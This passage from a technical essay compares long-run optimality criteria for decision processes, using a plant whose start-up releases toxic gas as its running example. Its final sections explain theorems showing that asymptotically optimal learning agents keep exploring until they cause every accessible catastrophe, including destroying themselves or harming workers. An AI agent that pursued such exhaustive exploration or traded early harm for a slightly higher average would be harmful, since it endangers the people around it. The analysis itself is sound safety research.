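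Averaging the lead over time solves the problem. The average is 1 − c, so the first choice is optimal if c is at most 1. In finite MDPs, this "average overtaking" criterion is equivalent to bias optimality. The sums that define bias also oscillate in such cases, and the same averaging gives them a value. But the long-run average reward is 1 for both choices, however large c is.

An agent that must reach a target state can have many policies that are certain to get there eventually, and the overtaking criterion can choose among them too. In an example from *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019), action a reaches the target with probability q at every step, while action b reaches it with probability one half at the first step and p at each later step. If q = 0.15 and p = 0.1, b takes 6 steps on average and a takes about 6.7, and b is more likely to meet any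 deadline of up to 10 steps. Action a is more likely to meet any longer deadline, so it is overtaking optimal, but it is the wrong choice if every step before the target is dangerous.

### Why a higher average still wins

All these criteria are lexicographic, meaning that the bias matters only if the averages are equal. Any gain in the average therefore outweighs any finite loss. C would still rank first if its advantage over A were a millionth of a point per step instead of 0.01. It would then need ten billion steps instead of a million to make up the 10,000 points it lost in the release, which is more than a million years of hourly steps.

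Reinhardt and colleagues similarly object that bias optimality picks the best of the tied policies but does not stop the average from ignoring short-term losses. It also depends on exact ties, which are uncommon when engineers estimate averages from measurements. If B's output after start-up were higher than A's by one part in a million, the tie-break would never apply.

Treating averages within, say, two per cent of each other as equal does not work well either, because the ranking can become circular. Suppose three policies have averages of 1, 1.015 and 1.03, and each has a worse start-up than the one before. The first policy then ranks above the second, and the second above the third, because of their better start-ups. But the third ranks above the first, because their averages differ by three per cent.

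Jonsson's axioms show how hard the priority of the average is to avoid. Four conditions on rankings of reward streams, all taken from his list, are enough to put C above A:

- Raising the reward at any one step makes a stream better.
- Swapping the rewards of two steps leaves a stream equally good.
- Adding the same stream to two others does not change how they rank.
- If one stream is better than another whenever both are cut off at any sufficiently late step, it is at least as good in full.

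The swapping condition makes 1,000 now and nothing later as good as nothing now and 1,000 later. Adding the same stream to both sides shows that moving reward from one step to another never changes how good a stream is, so streams that end are ranked by their totals. If both streams are cut off at any point after step 1,000,010, C has the higher total, which makes C at least as good as A. The same argument shows that a version of C that starts with one point less is also at least as good as A. C is better than that version by the condition on raising a reward, so C is strictly better than A.

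Ordinary average reward violates the first condition, which is why Jonsson calls it the criterion "most easily criticized". Bias optimality satisfies all four, so someone who still refuses C has to reject one of them. The obvious candidate is the swapping condition, and rejecting it allows discounting. Jonsson notes that the rewards may stand for the welfare of successive generations, in which case swapping means treating generations equally and is harder to give up.

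Defending C also requires the plant to run long enough for C to earn back the 10,000. In 50 years of hourly operation, C would earn back only 4,380.

### Transient value

Bias describes a fixed policy in a known MDP. A learning agent's policy is not fixed, and its designer may know only that the true MDP belongs to some set of possible ones. Wang and Si define a measure of early losses for this situation. Let α be the best average reward that is attainable in the least favourable of the possible MDPs. For each possible MDP, take the running total

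E[(r₁ − α) + (r₂ − α) + … + (r_T − α)]

and find the lowest level to which it keeps returning as T grows. The transient value of a policy is the lowest such level over all the possible MDPs.

If the MDP is known and only A and B are available, α is 1 and their transient values equal their biases, −10 and −10,010. Adding C raises α to 1.01. A then falls short of α by 0.01 at every step, so its transient value is minus infinity, while C's is −10,010.1. The measure therefore ranks policies lexicographically, first by long-run average reward and then by early losses.

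No policy can have an infinitely high transient value. Wang and Si prove that it is at most the span of the bias function in the least favourable MDP (assuming that the set contains one). Their proof uses the equation that defines the best policy in that MDP. At any step, an agent can earn more than the best average, α, only by moving to a state whose bias is lower by at least as much. Over a run, the changes in bias add up to the difference between the first and last states' biases, so the agent's total gain over α cannot exceed the span.

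A policy can achieve the best long-run average and still have unlimited total losses. The proof needs only one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 1, so the best average is 1. The policy takes the good action most of the time but adds a block of bad actions before each checkpoint, and the checkpoints lie further and further apart. By the nth checkpoint, it has taken the bad action in about 1/n of all steps. That share goes to zero, so the average is optimal. With checkpoints at 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the policy has lost about 167,000 units of reward after a million steps and 111 million after a billion. The losses keep growing without limit, so the policy's transient value is minus infinity.

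This policy goes wrong infinitely often. If rewards are bounded, a single catastrophe of finite length always causes a finite loss, as in B, but that loss can be arbitrarily large.

Wang and Si also allow a weight w(T) on the running total, which shrinks as T grows. With w(T) = 1/√T, a finite weighted total means the loss grows no faster than the square root of time. This connects transient value to regret, because a policy whose regret grows at that rate in the least favourable MDP has a finite weighted total. The unweighted transient value of a typical learning algorithm is still minus infinity, because the algorithm never stops exploring.

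### A policy that keeps the loss bounded

To avoid this, Wang and Si construct a policy that explores only when it has evidence that it needs to. It runs in periods of 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on. At the start of each period, the agent assumes that it is in the least favourable MDP and follows the best fixed policy for it. As it acts, it tests this assumption by computing how many times more likely the observed state changes are under a broad mixture of other models than under the assumed model. If that ratio reaches a threshold, or if the agent sees a change that the assumed model rules out, it switches to an ordinary learning algorithm until the next period begins.

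The threshold rises from one period to the next. In period j, which lasts 2ʲ steps, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2^(−ζj), where ζ is a number above 1 that the designer chooses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a false alarm reduces total reward by at most 2ʲ, the length of the period. With ζ = 2, the expected loss in period j is at most 2ʲ × 2^(−2j) = 2^(−j), and the expected loss over all periods is at most 1. The threshold can rise this fast because the time the test needs to detect a wrong model grows only with the logarithm of the threshold.

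The resulting guarantee is

transient value ≥ −(2^ζ / (2^ζ − 1)) × span − 1 / (2^(ζ−1) − 1),

where the span is that of the fixed policy's bias in the least favourable MDP. For a span of 10 this gives about −14.3 with ζ = 2 and −10.4 with ζ = 5. A learning algorithm on its own would have no finite bound.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The designer knows the set of possible MDPs well enough to find the least favourable one and its best policy, and there is only one such MDP.
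- The true MDP stays the same throughout.
- Every possible MDP is weakly communicating, which excludes traps.
- In the least favourable MDP, the fixed policy must keep visiting every state. Otherwise, every other possible MDP has to behave differently in the states that the policy does keep visiting, so that the test can notice the difference.

Wang and Si believe that a more complicated policy could do without this last assumption, but probably not with such a simple bound.

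The measure also has a gap, because it compares rewards with α, the best average in the least favourable MDP, even if the true MDP is better. Suppose α is 0.9 and the agent is in an MDP where it can average 1. If the learning algorithm causes a release that loses 10,000 in reward, a surplus of 0.1 per step makes up the loss within 100,000 steps, and the running total then rises for ever, so the release does not lower the transient value at all. The release can also happen more than once, because the agent can start learning from scratch in every period, and about 19 periods begin in the first million steps.

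### Convergence and stability in control theory

Control engineers faced a similar problem long before reinforcement learning existed. They often want a system to settle at an equilibrium, a point where it stays if nothing disturbs it. An equilibrium is attractive if every path that starts close enough converges to it, but a path may travel far from the equilibrium before converging. To prevent this, engineers also require Lyapunov stability, which means that for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that every path starting within δ of the equilibrium always stays within ε of it.

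An equilibrium with both properties is asymptotically stable. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) points out that neither property implies the other, and that one corresponds to a safety property and the other to a liveness property, which a system can still meet however it has behaved for any finite time so far.

A well-known system called Artstein's circles converges without being stable. In its simplest form, a point (x, y) in the plane moves according to

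dx/dt = x² − y², dy/dt = 2xy.

Every point off the horizontal axis travels along a circle through the origin and eventually approaches the origin. A point that starts at (0.01, 0.000001) is 0.01 units from the origin. At time 100 it is 100 units away, and at time 200 it is back within 0.01. A point that starts closer, at (0.001, 0.00000001), also travels 100 units away, only later. Points on the positive horizontal axis never return, which is why *The strong stability of the Perron-Frobenius semigroup and almost global attractivity* (2026) describes such attraction as "almost global". *Converging outer approximations to global attractors using semidefinite programming* (2020) mentions another standard case, Vinograd's example, in which all paths converge to an unstable equilibrium.

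A common deadline for convergence can replace the separate stability condition. *Non-coercive Lyapunov functions for infinite-dimensional systems* (2016) explains that convergence implies stability if all paths from a given neighbourhood get near the equilibrium by a common deadline and stay there, and if paths that start very close stay close for any fixed length of time. The second condition covers the time before the deadline, and the first covers the time after it. Artstein's circles have no common deadline, because the points that start nearest the origin can take longest to leave and come back.

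Requiring asymptotic stability is stricter than using a tie-break in one respect. It rules out an unstable system however quickly or accurately the system converges, whereas a tie-break would accept policy C for a slightly higher average. But the requirement covers only paths that start near the equilibrium, so it excludes a plant that starts cold, far from its normal running state. It also limits only the distance from the equilibrium, so a toxic release close to the equilibrium would not violate it.

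## Giving weight to both the near and the far future

All the criteria in the last section compare long-run averages first, so they rank policy C, the toxic start-up with slightly higher output, above policy A, the clean start-up. An objective can avoid this by counting early and late rewards in a single score, but someone then has to decide how much each period counts.

### Fixed discounting

With a discount factor γ, the reward at step t gets the weight (1 − γ) × γᵗ⁻¹. These weights add up to 1. The first ten add up to 1 − γ¹⁰ and all the later ones to γ¹⁰, so

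value of A = γ¹⁰,

value of C = −1000 × (1 − γ¹⁰) + 1.01 × γ¹⁰.

C has the higher value if 1000.01 × γ¹⁰ is more than 1000. That requires γ¹⁰ to be above 0.99999, so γ must be above about 0.999999, the threshold mentioned in the last section.

Dewanto and Gallagher point out that (1 − γ)/γ can represent an interest rate. If a step lasts an hour, the threshold corresponds to about 0.9 per cent a year. An operator who discounts at 5 per cent a year therefore chooses the clean start, and one who discounts at 0.5 per cent chooses the release.

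So discounting does count early harm if the rate is high enough, but a high rate gives the distant future almost no weight. At γ = 0.999 per hour, A has a value of 0.99 and C a value of −8.96, while a reward one year ahead counts for about 1/6,400 of a reward now. A plant that starts cleanly, runs normally until step 5,000 and then releases gas at every step for ever, at −1000 per step, has a value of −5.7. A catastrophe that begins after seven months and never ends therefore scores better than C's ten-hour release at the start.

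Economists have the same worry about climate change and nuclear waste. Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, considers the destruction of the Earth in 200 years. She writes that, at a discount rate of 5 per cent, the lost output would justify spending no more on prevention than people spend on an apartment. Her figure is too low, although the discounted value is still very small relative to the loss. Discounting at 5 per cent for 200 years divides a sum by about 17,000, so a year's world output of $30 trillion would shrink to $1.7 billion.

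### No dictatorship of the present or the future

Chichilnisky ranks infinite streams of welfare, in which each generation's welfare is a number between 0 and 1. She proposes two axioms, each forbidding a kind of dictatorship.

A ranking is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it places one stream above another, there is some generation after which welfare in both streams could be changed in any way and the first stream would still rank higher. A ranking is a dictatorship of the future if changing the welfare of any finite number of early generations never affects how it ranks streams.

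Discounting with any fixed discount factor is a dictatorship of the present. If one stream leads another by 0.1, the weights after some generation add up to less than 0.05, so no changes after that generation can close the gap. In the example of the plant with the endless release, at γ = 0.999, even the worst possible rewards after step 5,000 cannot bring the clean start below C.

Any ranking that ignores every finite set of early generations, such as the long-run average, is a dictatorship of the future, and the second axiom excludes it.

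Chichilnisky also requires a complete ranking, in which every stream gets a single numerical score, and requires that score to rise whenever any one generation becomes better off. Completeness rules out the overtaking criterion, which leaves some pairs of streams unranked.

It might seem that no ranking could meet all these conditions. Her solution is easiest to see with a finite number of generations: give them declining weights, then give the last one some extra weight. With endless generations, the score becomes

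W(u) = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃ + … + φ(u),

where uₜ is the welfare of generation t, the weights λₜ are positive and have a finite sum, and φ(u) is a positive multiple of the limit of the stream. Some streams have no limit. For those, a result called the Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that φ can be extended consistently, but gives no formula for it.

In *What Is Sustainable Development?*, Chichilnisky (1997) restates her proof that every continuous ranking that meets the axioms has this form, provided that the rate at which it trades one generation's welfare against another's does not depend on how well off those generations are.

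Neyman (2023), in *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs*, reaches a similar result from a principle about money. If one stream's running total never falls behind another's, the first stream is at least as good. Together with additivity, this implies that every valuation is a weighted average of an "impatient" part, whose weights on payoffs never increase with time, and a "patient" part, which depends only on the long-run behaviour of the running average. Either part can have zero weight, so Neyman's principle allows both dictatorships, which Chichilnisky's axioms exclude.

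### The plant under a mixed score

Researchers had already applied the same idea to MDPs. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* (1992) proposes a combination of discounted and average reward, and Liu and Filar (1995), in *Weighted Markov Decision Processes with Perturbation*, study what happens to it when the transition probabilities change slightly. With a weight w on the long-run average, the score is

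(1 − w) × discounted value + w × average reward.

At γ = 0.999, A's discounted value is 9.945 higher than C's, and C's average reward is 0.01 higher than A's. C therefore scores higher overall only if 0.01 × w exceeds 9.945 × (1 − w), which requires w, the weight on average reward, to be above about 0.999. If the two parts had equal weight, C would need to produce about 6 per step instead of 1.01 to make up for its release.

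The long-run part also corrects the worst fault of discounting. The plant that releases gas for ever from step 5,001 has an average of −1000, so it ranks below C when w is above 0.0032. With any w between 0.0032 and 0.998, the clean start ranks first, C second and the endless release last.

That is a comfortable range, but it depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99999, C wins when w is above 0.9. Liu and Filar prove that if γ is close enough to 1, one policy is best for every w. In the plant, this happens when γ is above 0.999999, and the best policy is C. The axioms do not fix γ or w, so the designer must choose both.

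### A release that is always better later

The mixed score has a more serious problem if the agent can choose when to act. Suppose the plant has started cleanly and earns 1 per step. At any time, the agent can convert it to the more productive state, which causes ten steps of release at −1000 each and then earns 1.01 per step forever.

Converting after T steps lowers the discounted value by 9.955 × γᵀ and raises the long-run average by 0.01. With γ = 0.999 and equal weights, the change in the score is

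½ × (0.01 − 9.955 × γᵀ).

Converting at once lowers the score by about 5. Converting after 6,900 steps leaves it unchanged, and converting after 10,000 steps raises it by 0.0048. The gain approaches 0.005 as T grows but never reaches it, so waiting one more step is always better and no optimal plan exists.

The usual reply is that a nearly optimal plan is good enough. Neyman proves that in every finite MDP, for any tolerance ε, some plan comes within ε of the best attainable score. The same plan works for all sufficiently similar valuations, which helps an operator who is unsure of the exact weights. Liu and Filar describe such a plan, which maximises discounted reward in the early stages and average reward in the later ones.

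In the plant, unfortunately, that means running cleanly for a year or so and then releasing the gas.

Any score of Chichilnisky's form gives almost no weight to a catastrophe that starts late enough and eventually ends. The weights λₜ have a finite sum, so the weights of all generations after some late date add up to almost nothing, and the limit ignores every catastrophe that ends. At γ = 0.999, an extra hundredth of a point in step 11 outweighs a release that begins after 20,000 steps and lasts a thousand years. The second axiom ensures that early generations count, but it does little for people who live between them and the infinitely distant future.

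Chichilnisky herself solves the problem of existence by letting the discount rate fall over time. She studies a renewable resource, such as a forest, that people value both for what they harvest and what they leave standing. In her model, an optimal plan exists if and only if the discount rate approaches zero. She adds that people seem to discount roughly this way, citing tentative evidence of rates of 15 per cent or more for periods up to about five years, 5 per cent for thirty to fifty years and 2 per cent for a century.

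A falling rate gives the plant a best date for the conversion, so an optimal plan now exists, but it still includes the release. If the weight of step t is proportional to 1/t², the score is highest when the release begins after about two million steps, or 229 years.

A constraint works better here. Chichilnisky (2009), in *Avoiding extinction*, states that maximising her type of score is equivalent to maximising discounted utility with a constraint on long-run survival. Suppose the plant's owners require a long-run average of at least 0.9 and otherwise maximise discounted reward at γ = 0.999. The clean start meets this requirement, while the endless release does not. The agent then has no reason to convert the plant, because conversion only lowers the discounted value. But if the owners required an average of at least 1.005, conversion would be compulsory, and the agent would again do best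 to postpone it.

### Plans that the agent does not keep

So far the agent has chosen a plan at the start and kept to it. If it instead recalculates the score at every step, counting the current step as the first, converting now always lowers the score by about 5, and converting later always scores slightly higher than never converting. The agent therefore keeps planning the release and never carries it out.

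This happens to benefit the workers, but the same habit can do harm. Suppose an overhaul reduces output by 10 units once and then raises it by 0.006 per step forever. With equal weights, an immediate overhaul is better than none, but at every step, waiting one more step is better still. The agent therefore never does the overhaul, which is the worst of its options.

Pure discounting avoids this problem because the value of a stream is a fixed combination of today's payoff and the value the rest of the stream will have tomorrow, so the agent has no reason to change its mind. Neyman calls a valuation with this property recursive, following the economist Tjalling Koopmans, and reports that only pure discounting and purely patient valuations have it.

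An agent can stay consistent by keeping to the original weights. These change as time passes, because the discounted part shrinks and the long-run part does not. If both start at one half, the share of the long-run average after T steps is

1 / (1 + γᵀ).

At γ = 0.999, the relative weight on the average reaches 0.993 after 5,000 steps and 0.999 after 6,900, when the agent starts to accept the release. A consistent agent with a mixed score therefore gradually becomes one that maximises the average.

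A policy that depends only on the plant's state cannot make this change, since a plant that runs normally is in the same state at step 100 and step 10,000. Such policies are called stationary, and *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* shows that they can do worse than policies that change over time. Replacing the average with a second discounted sum, with a discount factor closer to 1, does not solve this problem. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) shows that there may be no stationary policy close to optimal when the sums have different discount factors.

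### Punishment in repeated games

Game theorists disagree about the long-run average too. In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round. Under the limit-of-means criterion, each player cares only about the long-run average of their payoffs.

Suppose two firms earn 2 each per round while both keep an agreement. A firm that breaks it earns 5 in that round. The other firm can respond with a price war, in which the offender earns 0 per round and the punisher earns −1. Two rounds of price war cost the offender 4, which is more than the 3 it gained by cheating, and cost the punisher 6.

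If the firms then return to the agreement, both have a long-run average of 2, the same as if there had been no price war. Under limit of means, the punisher therefore loses nothing by carrying out its threat, even if the price war lasts a million rounds. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley used this feature to show that threats of finite punishment can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves.

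The overtaking criterion compares running totals, so the 6 units the injured firm loses in the price war always count. The firm would do better to forgive, so its threat is not credible on its own. Ariel Rubinstein studied repeated games with this criterion, where players also need a reason to punish. One way to give them a reason is to punish any firm that fails to punish. A firm that avoids the price war saves 6, so it must face four rounds of punishment, in which it loses 8. The other firm loses 12 in those rounds, so it must face seven rounds if it refuses to punish, and so on.

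With discounting, the payoff that players lose by punishing also counts, and punishments can grow only so large. Even an endless price war reduces the offender's discounted payoff by only 2/(1 − γ), or 200 at γ = 0.99. Past a certain point, lengthening punishments no longer deters anyone, and the players need another incentive, such as a reward for the punisher.

### Counting every generation equally

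Many philosophers and economists object to any discounting of welfare, however small. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) quotes Frank Ramsey's 1928 remark that discounting "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The objection also applies to Chichilnisky's score, which gives weight to the future as a whole but still counts a unit of welfare for an early generation more than the same unit for a much later one.

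No numerical score can fully answer the objection. Neyman cites Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra's proof that no function can assign a number to every endless stream so that swapping two generations never changes the number and making everybody better off always raises it.

Jonsson and Voorneveld therefore give up the single number and compare streams in pairs. Under their criterion, limit-discounted utilitarianism, a stream u is at least as good as a stream v if

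lim inf (γ → 1) of [(u₁ − v₁) + γ(u₂ − v₂) + γ²(u₃ − v₃) + …] ≥ 0.

The lim inf is the lowest level to which u's discounted lead keeps returning as γ approaches 1. If the differences between the two streams have a finite sum, this level is that sum. A beats B by exactly 10,000, the full loss from the release. The same release in a plant that is already running counts as a loss of 10,010, whether it happens next week or in a million years. This fixes the flaw in the mixed score, which gives almost no weight to a late catastrophe.

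The criterion follows from three axioms for all pairs of streams whose difference has a finite sum or eventually repeats. Two of them were among Jonsson's conditions in the last section: raising any one reward makes a stream better, and adding the same stream to two others does not change their ranking. Under the third, the Compensation Principle, inserting a new generation at the front leaves a stream equally good if that generation receives the stream's long-run average. For example, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is as good as ½, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, a pair that the overtaking criterion cannot rank.

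But limit-discounted utilitarianism brings back the original problem by ranking C above A, for the same reason that Blackwell optimality does. Treating all periods equally protects people from a late release only if the release gives nobody a permanent benefit.

The criterion also leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Jonsson and Voorneveld construct a stream whose discounted sum keeps moving between ¾ and 1 as γ approaches 1, so the criterion cannot rank it against a stream that starts with 0.9 and is zero afterwards. They cite proofs that any explicitly described ranking that treats generations equally and counts every improvement must leave some pairs unranked.

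A forum post, *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, reports a result by Jonsson that the criterion can compare any two streams from an MDP with finitely many options at each step. This is true for stationary policies in a finite MDP, for the same reason that a Blackwell optimal policy always exists there. It is not true for all policies, because an agent that can choose a reward of −1, 0 or 1 at every step can produce Jonsson and Voorneveld's unrankable stream.

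## Agents guaranteed to become optimal in every environment

The weighted scores in the last section rank policies whose consequences are already known. Theorists proposed asymptotic optimality for an agent that instead knows almost nothing about its environment and has to learn by trial and error. The definition ignores any finite catastrophe, as the plant example showed. Under a mild assumption, an agent that explores enough to meet it will also eventually cause every catastrophe that stays within its reach.

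### A guarantee for a learner that rules nothing out

Lattimore and Hutter had in mind an agent that could learn chess, driving or mowing the lawn just by doing it. They wanted it to succeed in every computable environment, meaning any that a computer program could simulate. If the laws of physics are computable, the real world is one of these. This class is far larger than the class of finite MDPs. It includes environments whose rules change after a million steps and environments that, like a conversation, never return to the same state.

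No deadline for learning could hold for every environment in the class, because a good action can stay hidden for any length of time. *AIXIjs* explains that agents are judged only in the limit because the time they need to learn depends on the environment.

Other standards are too easy to meet or depend on assumptions. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that every policy meets this standard in the class of all computable environments. An agent's average performance over all environments is more informative, but it depends on how much weight each environment gets. Asymptotic optimality needs no weights, because it requires the gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value to shrink to zero in every environment. The strong version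 requires this of the gap itself, and the weak version requires it of the gap's average over time.

### How agents meet the guarantee

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can meet the strong version. Suppose that one action, "up", gives a reward of ½, another, "down", gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking "down" 29 times in a row, since each such run pulls its value well below ½. But another computable environment looks the same until then, after which the 29th "down" in a row, and every one after it, gives a reward of 1. The best plan there has a value of about 0.75, but the agent never discovers it and gets at most 0.5.

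A randomized policy can avoid this. If the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, its chance of exploring goes to zero, but it never stops exploring for good. It explores about 14 times in the first million steps and about 21 times in the first billion.

For the weak version, Lattimore and Hutter built an agent that normally acts as if the real environment is the first one on a long list that fits everything it has seen. At each time step t, it has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of random actions, and these bursts slowly get longer. The agent meets the weak version in deterministic environments with ordinary discounting. Under some discount functions that make the agent increasingly far-sighted, no policy meets even the weak version.

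Later agents are Bayesian, which means they start with a prior probability for each possible environment and update these probabilities as they learn. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study an agent that draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The true environment keeps a positive probability, so the agent continues to draw it and learns what the best policy really earns. If a false environment seems to offer more, the agent eventually draws it too, follows the best policy for it and finds out whether that policy really earns more.

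Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap goes to zero. They also show that Thompson sampling fails the strong version. In their counterexample, the agent can earn ½ per step or take a two-step detour that earns nothing but might lead to something better. After the first step, turning back would be best, but the agent has committed to the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value at that moment is at least 0.045 below the best attainable. This happens infinitely often, so the gap does not converge to zero. They did not settle whether the agent meets the weak version, though later papers describe it as weakly asymptotically optimal.

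BayesExp, another weakly optimal agent, explores in bursts whenever it expects exploration to shift its beliefs by more than a threshold, which falls over time. The bursts become rarer because the prior leaves only a finite amount to learn.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, were the first to meet the strong version in all computable environments, including random ones. They assume that the agent does not become ever more far-sighted. Their agent, Inq (short for "inquisitive"), considers exploratory expeditions of every length m. At each step it follows a given expedition with a probability that rises with the expected information, up to 1/(m²(m + 1)). It never commits to finishing an expedition, which avoids the failure of Thompson sampling. If an agent got stuck in long expeditions, its value would drop repeatedly.

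The newest such agent, by Kim and Lee, is simpler in this respect. It takes random actions at a fixed rate forever, so its guarantee leaves a small permanent gap between its performance and the optimum.

No agent that a computer can run meets the standard in every computable environment. For any computable deterministic policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from the policy and 0 otherwise, so an agent that follows the policy never receives any reward. Cohen and colleagues note that a similar argument covers random policies and the strong version of the standard. Experiments therefore use approximations in small environments.

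### Why such an agent must try everything

Leike and colleagues remark that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might contain hidden treasure. Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this claim in their paper on curiosity and destruction.

Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1. Its one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value does not approach 1. The agent may get the maximal reward infinitely often, but it must not settle into near-maximal reward for ever. If the plant's normal operation earns the highest reward on the scale, the agent has nothing better to find and could stop exploring. If the scale leaves room for anything better, such as the slightly higher output of policy C, the assumption holds. Cohen and colleagues add that their conclusions apply to all the known asymptotically optimal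 agents even without this assumption, because those agents keep exploring.

The first step of the proof is the "try everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in that situation will infinitely often carry out any given finite course of action that a program could describe.

Suppose the plant yields a reward of 0.9 per step, and the course of action is to open a relief valve for one step while the wind blows towards the town. The agent has done this four times, with bad results, and never does it again, although the wind keeps returning. A second environment is identical to the real one until the valve opens in that wind for the fifth time, after which every reward is 1.

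This second environment is computable if the real one is, because a program that simulates the real one only has to count valve openings up to five as well. The agent never opens the valve a fifth time, so it has the same experiences in both environments. But in the second, a value of 1 is available every time the wind turns, while the agent's own value stays near 0.9. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal there. The guarantee covers every computable environment, so an agent that has it cannot stop after four openings.

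Longer courses of action need an extra argument, because discounting might make the final reward not worth waiting for. With a discount factor of 0.9, ten steps without reward followed by a reward of 1 at every later step are worth only about 0.35. Cohen and colleagues extend the course one step at a time. The argument about the valve shows that the agent takes the first step infinitely often. Each time it does, there is a computable environment in which one more step would immediately bring maximal reward. The agent must therefore also take the second step infinitely often, and the same reasoning extends to courses of any length.

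The invented environments can be absurd, such as one where a fifth gas release leads to paradise, because the guarantee applies to implausible environments as much as to plausible ones.

The lemma is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents because it covers only situations that take up a positive share of all time. That includes a wind that blows on one day in a hundred, but not one that blows only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

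### From trying everything to destruction

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if some fixed course of action, started from some recurring situation, would bring it about with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise, they say the event becomes inaccessible.

The theorem follows quickly. If the event stays accessible, the lemma implies that the agent carries out the dangerous course of action infinitely often. After N separate attempts, the chance that the event has not yet happened is at most

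(1 − ε)ᴺ.

If an event has a chance ε of one in a thousand on each attempt, the probability that it has not happened is about 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and 0.005 per cent after 10,000, and it goes to zero as the number of attempts N grows. So for any event, with probability 1, it either happens or becomes inaccessible.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this ability incapacitated. They defend the word by pointing out that a person who can't get hold of anything dangerous, not even a pen, can do very little. The proof doesn't depend on the definition of destruction, which could be that all later rewards are 0 or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

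The event can also be harm to somebody else. An asymptotically optimal agent in charge of the plant will eventually blind the workers unless that event becomes inaccessible. This could happen if the owners install a lock that the agent can never get around, the workers leave, or the agent has already destroyed itself. The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes comes first. It also applies to welcome events, such as finding a cleaner way to start the plant.

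A disaster that counts as inaccessible can also have a substantial chance of happening. Suppose the owners improve their defences after every attempt, so that the chance of a disaster is one in four on the first attempt, one in eight on the second, and halves again on each later attempt. The chance eventually falls below any fixed ε > 0, so the disaster counts as inaccessible, but the probability that it happens at some point over unlimited attempts is about 42 per cent.

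### No date and no odds

"With probability 1" refers to an unlimited future. If an agent attempts a dangerous action with probability 1/t at step t, and each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, then the disaster is certain eventually, but its probability takes about 10³⁰⁰ steps to reach one half. Another agent with the same guarantee might cause the disaster in the first minute. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two agents, so an operator can't use it to calculate the probability of disaster in the next fifty years.

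Experiments suggest that the danger is not always remote. Cohen and colleagues tested approximations of Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that gives a reward of −30 per step forever. All three agents explored until they fell into traps. A small grid with so many traps is an extreme case, and the agents started with almost no idea where the traps were.

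The breadth of the agent's hypotheses matters more. A reader of Cohen's forum post about *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow and so don't need to explore so exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

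The objection is right about the theorem. The lemma works only if the agent is required to succeed in the invented environment, where paradise suddenly arrives. An engineer who excludes every environment where venting gas brings permanent bliss removes the agent's reason to keep venting. Cohen's reply addresses a different, more ordinary problem. An agent that doesn't know whether a new procedure is better or ruinous can't safely find out by trying it, however sensible its other beliefs are.

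### The comparison with regret

Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret fall into traps in environments that contain them. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than sublinear regret and still leads to destruction or incapacitation.

Leike and colleagues show that in a recoverable environment, and with a suitable discount function, an agent whose expected gap goes to zero also meets the stronger requirement of sublinear regret. An environment is recoverable if the best value attainable at step t after the worst possible behaviour approaches the best value attainable after the best behaviour as t grows. The result does not apply to the ruined plant, which is not recoverable.

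The condition is hard to meet even where every mistake can be undone. With a fixed discount factor, the agent looks only a limited distance ahead, so recovery has to get faster and faster for the difference between the agent's value and the optimal value to vanish. Leike and colleagues therefore prefer a discount function that makes the agent look gradually further ahead.

Regret is a stricter measure than asymptotic optimality for traps, but it can be more lenient about rare mistakes. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent that errs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, like the plant with ever rarer releases, has sublinear regret but fails the strong version of asymptotic optimality.

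### An agent that decides to stop exploring

A Bayesian can reply that nobody should want this much exploration. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, gives every computable environment a prior probability and always takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI explores only where it expects exploration to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI can stop exploring too early to be asymptotically optimal.

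Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent. Action 0 always pays ½. Action 1 pays 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or else it pays 0 for ever. The agent gives "for ever" a probability of ½ and each switching step i = 0, 1, 2, … a probability of

1 / (2(i + 1)(i + 2)).

The discount factor is 0.9.

At step 0, there is a one-in-four chance that action 1 already pays 1. If the agent tries it once and goes back to action 0 after a failure, the expected value is

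0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

Never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore.

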